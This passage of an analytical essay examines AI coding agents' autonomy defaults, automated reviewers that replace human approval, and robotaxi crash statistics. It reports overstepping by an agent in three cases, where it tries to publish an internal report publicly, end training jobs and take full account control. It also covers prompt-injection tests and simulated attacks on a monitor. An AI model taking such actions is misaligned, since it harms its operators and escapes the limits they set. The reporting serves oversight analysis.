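Anthropic's documentation says that by late November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with one exception for health-care data. Vaughan's account shows that in August, Codex users had to turn on the automated reviewer themselves.

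Auto mode has made Claude Code more like Codex by letting it edit files in the project folder without review. A second model still checks destructive commands inside the folder, such as one that would discard unrecorded work, whereas Codex's reviewer checks only requests that would already have needed approval.

The October extension went beyond the published evidence. Anthropic notes that the data in its August study cover only Claude Code, though it says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. Mistakes in an app that handles email or documents differ from mistakes in a code folder. For example, version control can't retrieve a message the agent has sent. Anthropic may have internal data on the other apps, or it may have assumed that its results for code would apply to them.

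### Why Anthropic changed its default first

Private information doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic moved first, because both companies had tested their reviewers and published encouraging results. Trębacz and colleagues called Auto-review a "safer default", although OpenAI kept it optional. They also warned users not to treat it as a guarantee of security, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

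Anthropic had some evidence that its product was safer. A company called Trajectory Labs tested how well coding agents resist hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.8% against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But the Claude models resisted almost every attempt even without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewers. Anthropic also paid for the tests, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

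A better explanation is that Anthropic had more to gain. Codex's sandbox already let 93% of the actions in OpenAI's sample proceed without a prompt, so automated review removed many more interruptions from Claude Code than from Codex. In the decision model, this makes removing the supervisor more profitable, so the firm will accept a higher error rate. Anthropic could therefore have changed its default before OpenAI even if both companies expected the same number of serious mistakes.

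### The enterprise exception

For about six weeks from 14 August, the same Anthropic product started developers on Team plans in auto mode by default and those on Enterprise plans in Manual mode. Both groups could use the same Claude models, and Anthropic had the same safety evidence for both, so the different defaults can't show that the company held different beliefs about the technology for each.

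Anthropic may have kept human approval as the default for Enterprise customers for longer because large companies have more valuable systems to damage, and complicated ones that the second model might misjudge. But in Anthropic's own study, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If Anthropic believed that result, the higher stakes were a reason to switch Enterprise customers first.

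Anthropic's stated reason for the exception was "giving admins time to review the change". The administrators of a large company may have to update security policies, tell the second model which systems to trust and warn their staff. The exception was temporary and administrators could keep the old default, which is consistent with that reason. Anthropic said in August that it planned to end the exception within about a month, and it did so in late September, slightly later than planned.

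If Anthropic had made the exception out of fear of liability, it would probably have lasted longer, since nothing suggests that the company's legal exposure to large customers fell in September. Contracts may still have mattered, because the second model's checks count towards an Enterprise customer's usage. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for these checks on 7 August and planned to do the same for the others when their default changed. Switching Enterprise customers while they were still charged for the checks could have raised their bills without their agreement.

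Some large customers had already made auto mode their default, so weak demand is a poor explanation. Garner Health, for example, had done so for all 550 employees. Customers that wanted the new mode could adopt it at any time, while those that disliked surprises could wait. A software company loses much more by annoying an employer with thousands of developers than by annoying one subscriber, so the stated reason is both plausible and commercial. Anthropic followed the same pattern in October, when it promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in its other apps.

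The remaining exception is organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe how a customer's administrator reviews a contract about patient data and turns on these settings in the same process. Developers in these organisations still start in Manual mode, but they can switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut or use a mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic would presumably have blocked auto mode if it thought the mode was too dangerous near patient records. Letting customers choose suggests that Anthropic wants organisations with special legal duties to make this decision themselves. Contracts and legal responsibility therefore explain the default better than a belief about safety does.

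Anthropic has also twice changed the default for runs with nobody present, such as a script that calls Claude Code overnight. On 29 September, it made auto mode the default for customers of outside cloud providers, and on 16 October it changed the default back to Manual, giving no reason in the changelog. Since nobody can answer a prompt during these runs, Manual mode refuses any action that would need one, unless the customer has arranged approval in advance. The Manual default therefore limits what the agent can do without adding human supervision.

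### What fewer prompts are worth

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The users chose auto mode, so some were probably busier or more skilled from the start. They may also have split their work into smaller pull requests, and extra code isn't always useful.

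Even a much smaller gain would matter, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer costs an employer $200,000 a year and auto mode adds 5% to what the developer produces. The gain is worth $10,000 a year, about 40 times the annual cost of a $20-a-month subscription. An employer that expected such a gain would put up with a fair number of small mistakes, and might switch to a rival product that interrupted its staff less.

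The companies also benefit from longer runs. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models working for hours on large tasks. Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a team of agents can't halt every few minutes to wait for a person. If ten agents each asked a question every five minutes, the developer running them would face one every 30 seconds.

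To make the change, Anthropic also gave up what it had charged subscribers for the second model's checks. It evidently expected to gain more than that from happier customers, fewer accidents or both, but the decision alone doesn't show which.

### What customers had already switched off

Many customers had stopped approving actions long before the default changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the tool not to ask again about commands.

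OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority had written very broad permissions, and they warn that frustrated users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Both companies presented automated review as an alternative to having no checks rather than to careful human review, which on this view many users would not have had anyway.

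Customers' choices also limit how much a new default can achieve. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. If people in the other sessions did as well as Anthropic's paid testers, they would catch about 10% of all dangerous commands. If the automated check replaced them and performed as it did in the study, it would catch about 67%, and three-quarters of the remaining misses would come from the sessions that customers had left unchecked. These estimates assume that dangerous commands are equally common in both groups of sessions.

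Anthropic let customers keep the defaults they had already chosen. It might ask a user who had chosen a different default whether to switch to auto mode, but only once, and it changed nothing for organisations that had fixed their own default. However, very broad permissions no longer apply while auto mode is on.

The actual level of supervision therefore depends on three parties. The agent's developer decides which settings exist and which is the default. An employer's administrator can remove some of them. In Codex, for example, an administrator can require the sandbox, and OpenAI does this for its own staff, according to its *Running Codex safely*. The user then chooses from the settings that remain.

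Anthropic and OpenAI let users of their coding agents turn off nearly all checks, although both put the word "dangerously" in the names of the commands that do this. The word warns users and makes it harder for them to complain later that they didn't know the risk. Tesla's customers can neglect the road, but Tesla offers no setting that makes this acceptable. A coding agent's default level of autonomy shows what its maker considers a sensible starting point for people who don't choose, and it can be well below the most the maker offers.

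### Agents that browse, buy and send messages

Agents that use websites can spend money or contact strangers, and developers usually require confirmation for particular kinds of action. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask before purchases, require the user to watch while it sent email, and refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. In December 2025, Google said its Chrome agent would ask before it opened banking or medical sites, signed in with a saved password, made a payment or sent a message. Perplexity's Comet browser asked before sensitive actions such as sending an email or placing an order. Microsoft's Edge agent asked for permission site by site, and users could choose how strict it was.

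When an agent must ask for approval before a purchase, it is hard to tell whether the firm is worried about harm or liability, because a mistaken purchase costs the user money and can also start a dispute about who authorised it. Asking also causes little inconvenience, since purchases are infrequent.

Google's prompt before a medical site makes sense as protection for private information. It probably has little to do with disputed payments, since reading a page doesn't involve one. OpenAI's refusal to make bank transfers also fits a concern about harm, because a transfer is hard to reverse. But the companies announced confirmation for purchases in general, not only for expensive ones. If they were thinking only about harm, they could let an agent buy a $5 item without asking. A click on every purchase is more useful as a record that the customer agreed to pay than as protection against harm.

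OpenAI draws a similar line in Codex when the agent works in other programs. An action in a connected app always needs approval if the app labels it destructive. When the agent operates other programs on the user's screen, the user still decides whether it may use each one, even with the automated reviewer on, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI keeps a person involved in some decisions about outside programs but lets a model decide whether a command may leave the sandbox. This fits a concern about harm, though the label rule works only if the app's maker has labelled its actions correctly.

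Convenience seems to influence how long a company keeps asking users to approve an agent's actions. In November 2025, Anthropic gave users of its Chrome extension the option to approve a plan once and let the agent carry out the whole task within that plan. The same update let them schedule recurring tasks, which start without the user. Eleven months later, the company announced that an automated check would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps. A wrong message or order could presumably do as much harm as before, though Anthropic may have judged that the agent had become less likely to make such mistakes.

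Some tasks leave little room to ask a person for approval. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* mentions browser agents that buy limited-release tickets and monitor eBay bids. A ticket may sell out before the customer approves the purchase. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that some browser agents give people very little chance to step in once a task begins, and that incoming emails or database changes often trigger the agents companies use internally. In such cases, people control the agent mainly by setting limits beforehand, such as a maximum price.

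Companies can also move the approval from the user to an administrator. Until July 2026, Anthropic's connection to Microsoft 365 could only search and read. It can now send email and change calendars, but only after a Microsoft administrator consents to the new permissions and an administrator turns the feature on for the organisation. That consent covers many later messages, so it offers little protection against one badly worded email, but it establishes that the employer, rather than an individual worker, accepted the risk.

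### What developers disclose about their agents

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities published in February 2026, compares 30 widely used agents. It grades autonomy on a five-level scale proposed by Feng and colleagues, in which the user is an operator at level 1 and an observer at level 5. It places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while a customer is designing them, and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use.

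Almost all of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so the models alone can't explain much of this spread in autonomy. The task also matters, since an agent that answers questions has less need to act alone than one that fills in forms. The company that builds the product matters too, because it sets its own rules for when a person must confirm an action, even when it buys the model from another company.

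Outsiders usually have little evidence about whether those rules work. The Index looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135. The missing share was 64% for browser agents, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents, so developers published least about the agents with the most autonomy. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

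AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists only four of the 13 most autonomous agents as having published any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of the other nine may have run such evaluations without publishing them. The four all come from companies that also make the underlying model. When another company builds a browser agent on one of these models, the published tests of the model don't show how often the finished product asks for approval before it pays, or how often its users read the request.

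## Costly signals and crash records as checks on what firms say

A firm with a dangerous product can make the same reassuring claims as a firm with a safe one. Outsiders can check those claims against what the firm does at its own risk and against its crash record.

### When an act carries information

Employers can't find out how able applicants are by asking them, because everyone would claim to be able. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could separate able applicants from the rest even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to finish. Employers would pay graduates more, and only able people would think the degree worth the effort. Economists call an act like earning this degree a costly signal.

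A costly signal separates safe firms from unsafe ones only if it costs a safe firm less than the benefit of looking safe and costs an unsafe firm more than that benefit. An expensive advertising campaign mostly fails this test because it costs the same whatever the firm's crash rate.

Cheap talk means statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can inform a listener, but only to the extent that the two sides want similar things. Suppose a city decides how many robotaxis a company may run. The right number equals the software's safety score, which can be anything from 0 to 100 and which only the company knows. The company always wants ten more cars than that.

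If the city believed exact scores, a company with a score of 60 would report 70 to get 10 extra cars. The company can credibly report only whether its score is above or below 30. The city then allows 65 cars if the score is above 30 and 15 if it is below, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with a score of 30 wants 40 cars, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so companies on either side of 30 have no reason to lie. If the company wanted 25 or more extra cars, the city could learn nothing from its reports. A company whose share price depends on robotaxis probably wants many extra cars.

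A court or regulator may punish a false claim, as Tesla found in California over the Autopilot name, but a vague claim is hard to prove false. In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Its head of AI software added that the reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. The same month, Electrek (2026) described a crash in Houston in which, according to Tesla's report to the regulator, an employee was driving remotely. Tesla may have thought that crash too minor to mention, or may not have counted it because the software wasn't in control.

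### A promise to pay for crashes

Sanford Grossman (1981) applied similar reasoning to guarantees in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller whose product rarely fails can cheaply promise to pay for failures, so buyers can learn about quality from whether the seller makes that promise.

Suppose two firms sell systems that each drive a car 10,000 miles a year without supervision. The safe system has 0.02 serious crashes per million miles and the unsafe one has 0.2. Each crash costs $5 million. A promise to pay for every crash would cost the safe firm $1,000 per car per year and the unsafe firm $10,000. If buyers will pay an extra $3,000 a year for a system that comes with the promise, the safe firm gains $2,000 per car by making it, while the unsafe firm would lose $7,000. (These numbers are invented.)

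In general, the promise separates the two firms when

m × r_safe × H < B < m × r_unsafe × H

where m is the miles each car drives on the system, r is the crash rate, H is the cost of a crash and B is what the firm gains by making the promise.

The promise stops distinguishing the safe firm from the unsafe one if m is small and B is not. Suppose the system works only in motorway traffic jams, and owners use it for 500 miles a year. The promise then costs the safe firm $50 per car and the unsafe firm $500. If the promise makes the whole brand look advanced, and so brings in more than $500 per car, both firms will make it. This is a reason to be cautious about treating Mercedes's promise to accept responsibility for Drive Pilot as evidence of safety, since the system worked only at limited speeds on a small set of roads.

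The promise also fails as a signal if the firm can't pay. With 10,000 cars each driving the full 10,000 miles, the unsafe firm would owe about $100 million a year. If victims could recover only $20 million before the firm went bankrupt, the promise would cost it at most $2,000 per car, so it would make the promise to earn the $3,000.

Even when the promise works as a signal, it shows only what the firm expects. A firm that believes its crash rate is 0.02 when the true rate is 0.2 will also make the promise, and will learn of its mistake when claims come in.

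### Ranking what firms do

The table ranks five acts by how much more they would cost a firm with an unsafe product, starting with the most informative.

| Act | What it costs a firm with an unsafe product | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting liability for a widely used product | Payment for each crash | The firm may be unable to pay |
| Removing the supervisor in public | Crashes in front of witnesses, lawsuits, perhaps the loss of its permits | Investors may reward the launch before the crashes accumulate |
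| Publishing full incident data | Customers, regulators and lawyers see its failures | Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the data are complete |
| Using its own product | Damage to its own work | Its staff know the product's faults and can work around them |
| Making safety claims | Little, unless somebody proves them false | Safe and unsafe firms can make the same claims |

Waymo's service largely combines the first two acts, because the car has no driver to take the blame. Makers of AI agents have done less, since their terms leave users with most of any loss and few outsiders see an agent's mistakes.

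Publishing complete incident data would signal a firm's confidence and also let readers work out the risk for themselves. American firms must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, so the informative choice is how much they add or withhold. Waymo lets researchers download the identification numbers of the federal reports behind its safety statistics, which makes omissions easier to catch.

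Anthropic uses its own product in the way the table describes, running auto mode by default for all its internal use of Claude Code. It describes three actions that the automated check stopped. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to shut down programs and delete jobs on a scale that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. In the third, it tried to get full control of the account when it only needed to read billing records.

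A company that expected the check to miss many such actions would be endangering its own research. But Anthropic chose these examples, and they are all successes. Its figures for failures are more informative. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic beforehand. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

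Refusing to use a product can be informative too. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) quotes former Tesla employees who labelled video from customers' cars. One said they would not ride in a Tesla robotaxi even for money. Labellers have seen failures that the public hasn't, including a car hitting a concrete wall. However, Tesla presumably sends them many clips because something went wrong, so they may misjudge how often the cars drive without trouble.

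### What silence can reveal

Grossman also argued that a seller who could prove its product's quality for free would be under pressure to disclose it. If four firms have 1, 2, 3 and 4 injury crashes per million miles and none publishes its rate, customers assume the average, 2.5, so the firms with rates of 1 and 2 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent firms have rates of 3 or 4 and assume 3.5, so the firm with a rate of 3 publishes as well. Only the firm with a rate of 4 stays silent, and customers can work out its rate from the other three.

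The argument requires customers to know that the firm has the evidence, and the firm to have no other reason for withholding it. Tesla's robotaxi crashes came close to testing it. For almost a year, Tesla asked NHTSA to hide its description of every crash as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed descriptions, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). These rivals had similar secrets to protect, so confidentiality doesn't explain Tesla's requests very convincingly. But Tesla may have had more to fear from the press than they did, because even its minor crashes get coverage.

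In May 2026, Tesla refiled its reports on all 17 crashes up to March with the descriptions visible, Electrek reported. A remote employee was driving in two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. These crashes were embarrassing for a company that sells autonomy, but far from the worst that Tesla could have been hiding. Observers were partly right to take its silence as a bad sign, but it would have been a mistake to assume the worst, as the theory recommends.

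Tesla still withholds the crash descriptions for its customers' cars. On 22 August 2026, a Model Y crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey motorway and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. The police said the Model Y's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". This doesn't show that the system caused the crash, or even that it was steering at the time, because the reporting rule covers any use in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla has redacted the description, which might settle the question.

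Tesla reported 207 driver-assistance crashes for May 2026, more than in any earlier month, according to ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge*. Tesla had so many more customers than before that it would probably have set a record even if the system had become safer. Its choice of which crash descriptions to release is more informative. It released 17 descriptions of mostly minor robotaxi crashes but not those of hundreds of customer crashes, some of them fatal. That would make sense if the company expected the customer crash descriptions to hurt it more, perhaps in court.

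### Insurance prices

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so its prices should be a more reliable guide to risk than a carmaker's statements. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile rate by about 50% for miles that Teslas drive with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised system. Insurance Journal reported that the offer began in Arizona on 26 January, and that Lemonade uses data from the car to tell when the software is driving.

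Lemonade's marketing supports the discount with Tesla's figures, which makes it weaker evidence than a discount based on Lemonade's own insurance claims. On one page, Lemonade cites Tesla's report of 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* justifies the same discount with seven times fewer major collisions, or 86% fewer. The discount stayed the same when the evidence for it changed, so it looks more like a round number that would attract Tesla owners than the result of a calculation. A customer who used the system only on highways would pay half price for those miles, although the first set of figures shows only 14% fewer crashes there.

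Lemonade still takes a financial risk, and it should find out fairly quickly if it is wrong. At the human claim rate in the Swiss Re study below, ten million miles would produce about 31 property damage claims, or about 15 if the system halved the rate. If Lemonade kept the discount after a few years of claims, that would be much better evidence than the launch price. Even then, the discount would apply to a car with a person watching, so it would reflect the combined risk of software and driver, not the safety of the software alone.

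*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), a study by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. The study used data from more than 500,000 claims to estimate that human drivers in the same areas would have had 78 and 26. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than that estimate. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

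Liability claims are a better measure than crash counts in one respect, because they mostly concern harm for which the insured party may be responsible. If another driver rear-ends a stationary Waymo, the crash will seldom lead to a liability claim against Waymo. But both injury claims were still open when the study came out, and Waymo employees co-wrote it. The study also didn't set a price for insurance. Swiss Re contributed data and its reputation, while Lemonade's offer risks money on much less published evidence.

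### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Per million miles, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. These figures come from Waymo, which counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction in serious crashes implies about three such crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had 58.

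A peer-reviewed paper supports the pattern over fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The main difficulty is finding comparable human data. Robotaxi companies must report almost any contact that does damage, while people don't call the police over a scratched bumper. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the police never hear about. Without that correction, Waymo's injury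 rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

Location matters even more, because human drivers have an estimated 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A national average would be a poor standard for either city, so Waymo uses local rates and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rates exclude motorways, so the comparison can't show how safe Waymo is there. They also include drunk and exhausted drivers, but a passenger may want to know whether Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver.

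The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 169, and 15 intersection crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 404. In many of the 88, somebody probably ran into the Waymo, which software can do little to prevent.

Waymo's employees produced most of this evidence, but the independent IIHS comparison also favoured Waymo. Waymo's decision to remove the driver has turned out well for road safety, but that does not show the company had enough evidence when it first made that decision.

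### How much a run without injuries proves

Tesla reports that its driverless robotaxis injured nobody between 22 January and 18 October 2026. The strength of this evidence depends on how many miles they drove. If injuries occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A firm with no injuries in N miles can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N. This is the rule of three, which earlier sections used for serious crashes.

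刘 gives the distance as 4.99 million kilometres, or about 3.1 million miles. This fits other figures. The fleet had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, and *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports 558,000 miles in its best week, which ended on 18 October. With a distance of 3.1 million miles, the upper bound is about 0.97 injury crashes per million miles.

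By Tesla's estimate, human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance, or 2.9 per million miles. If that estimate is right, they would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none. So if these figures are right, the record is good evidence that the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but it doesn't show that they are as safe as Waymo's. At Waymo's rate, Tesla's cars would have had about two injury crashes on average and a 12% chance of none, so their true rate could be the same as Waymo's, lower, or up to about 45% higher.

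Waymo's early record was also clean. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, found no reported injuries in the company's first million driverless miles. At Waymo's present injury rate, there would be about a 51% chance of having none in a million miles. Its results in newer cities also rest on small samples. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none.

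Combining Tesla's injury figure of zero with its later total of 10 million autonomous miles would be a mistake. The injury claim only runs to 18 October, and Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether the larger total includes supervised miles.

### What Tesla's federal reports add

The federal crash reports don't quite match Tesla's figure of zero. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 incident in Dallas, in which a robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks. One rider later claimed to have sought medical care, and Tesla's report lists a minor injury with hospitalisation.

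Tesla may have left this case out of its safety report because nobody confirmed an injury. If a human taxi driver had hit the pothole, the police would probably never have known. But Waymo counts alleged injuries, so a comparison between the two companies should probably include it. Counting one injury crash instead of none raises Tesla's upper bound from 0.97 to about 1.5 per million miles, which is still below the human estimate but more than twice Waymo's rate. The count could change again. EVXL points out that Tesla took five months to add an injury to its report on a July 2025 crash.

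Tesla's incidents per driverless mile seem to have fallen by about half, even though the number of incidents rose. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless incidents of all kinds up to the end of September. It describes a surge from nine incidents between May and July to fifteen in August and September. But the cars had driven only 380,000 driverless miles by Tesla's July results, and nearly 2 million by the end of September.

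Critics have also compared such totals with the wrong figure for human drivers. In February 2026, commentators compared Tesla's rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, recorded with safety monitors on board, with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Tesla's total included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph (Fortune, 2026), a crash few people would report to the police.

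Remote driving makes it harder to say which miles are driverless. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since Tesla removed its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote driver in control at the time of a crash. Tesla could reasonably exclude these cases from a test of its software, but passengers and pedestrians face the risk of the whole service, including remote driving.

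Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites three videos as evidence and lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has not decided whether the petition has merit. If the allegation is true, a car could speed past schools for a long time before it hit a child, and its injury record would not show the danger until then.

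### Tesla's record with a driver watching

Tesla's supervised system has a far longer record, but the comparison with human drivers is weaker. According to 刘, the company said at its December 2026 shareholder meeting that cars using the system had one-ninth as many major collisions as the US average and one-seventh as many minor ones.

Tesla says it estimates the US average by comparing the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing with the miles that all American vehicles drive. For its own cars, it focuses on airbag deployments and similar events, which is a slightly different measure. The government data also lack a suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the proportions from manual driving of its own cars. It estimates minor collisions the same way. The company acknowledges that these assumptions could make the estimated average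 too high or too low.

Tesla considers a comparison with its own manually driven cars more reliable, and it is right, because this removes differences in vehicle age and equipment. Such a comparison probably also gives less dramatic results. The 52% reduction that Lemonade quotes may come from one, and it is much smaller than a factor of seven. But drivers still choose when to switch the system on. If they drive themselves in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, the system's record will contain the easier miles.

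Tesla counts collisions even when the driver or the system itself turned off automated driving shortly before impact, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. This keeps late shutoffs from lowering the crash count. However, Tesla publishes no injury rates because it collects the data automatically from cars, which can detect when an airbag deploys but can't detect injuries such as a broken wrist.

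| | Waymo, driverless | Tesla, driverless | Tesla, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 22 January to 18 October 2026 | Crashes from January to September 2026 |
| Miles | 271.3 million | About 3.1 million | Billions |
| Injury crashes | About 183, regardless of fault | None by Tesla's count; at least one alleged injury in federal reports | No rate published |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | About 80 | None by Tesla's count | 950 in federal reports |
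| Human comparison | City streets in the same areas | Police data for the same distance | All US vehicles and roads, or manually driven Teslas |
| Human help | Remote staff advise | Remote staff sometimes drive | The customer watches and takes over |

The last row is the biggest obstacle to a fair comparison because the supervised record, like Lemonade's claims, reflects the combined performance of the software and the drivers supervising it.

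### How long it takes to learn about deaths

In the United States, about 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. At 558,000 miles a week, Tesla's robotaxis would take more than eight years to cover that distance, though the fleet is growing quickly. Waymo, which averaged 3.9 million miles a week in spring 2026, would take about 15 months.

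Waymo has already passed 250 million miles, but at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars, apparently because of other road users' mistakes. Two deaths in 271 million miles would put the upper bound on its death rate at about 2.3 per 100 million miles, so even Waymo can't yet show from deaths alone that it beats the national rate. By the time a firm has driven far enough to show this, it will have changed its software many times, and its early miles may be weak evidence about the version on the road.

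Serious injuries are common enough that a large fleet can be judged on them sooner. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have been expected to have 58, which is strong evidence that they have fewer such crashes than human drivers do. Tesla's driverless cars haven't travelled far enough for this test. Over their 3.1 million miles, human drivers crashing at the average rate in Waymo's cities would have had 0.65 serious crashes, and about an even chance of having none.
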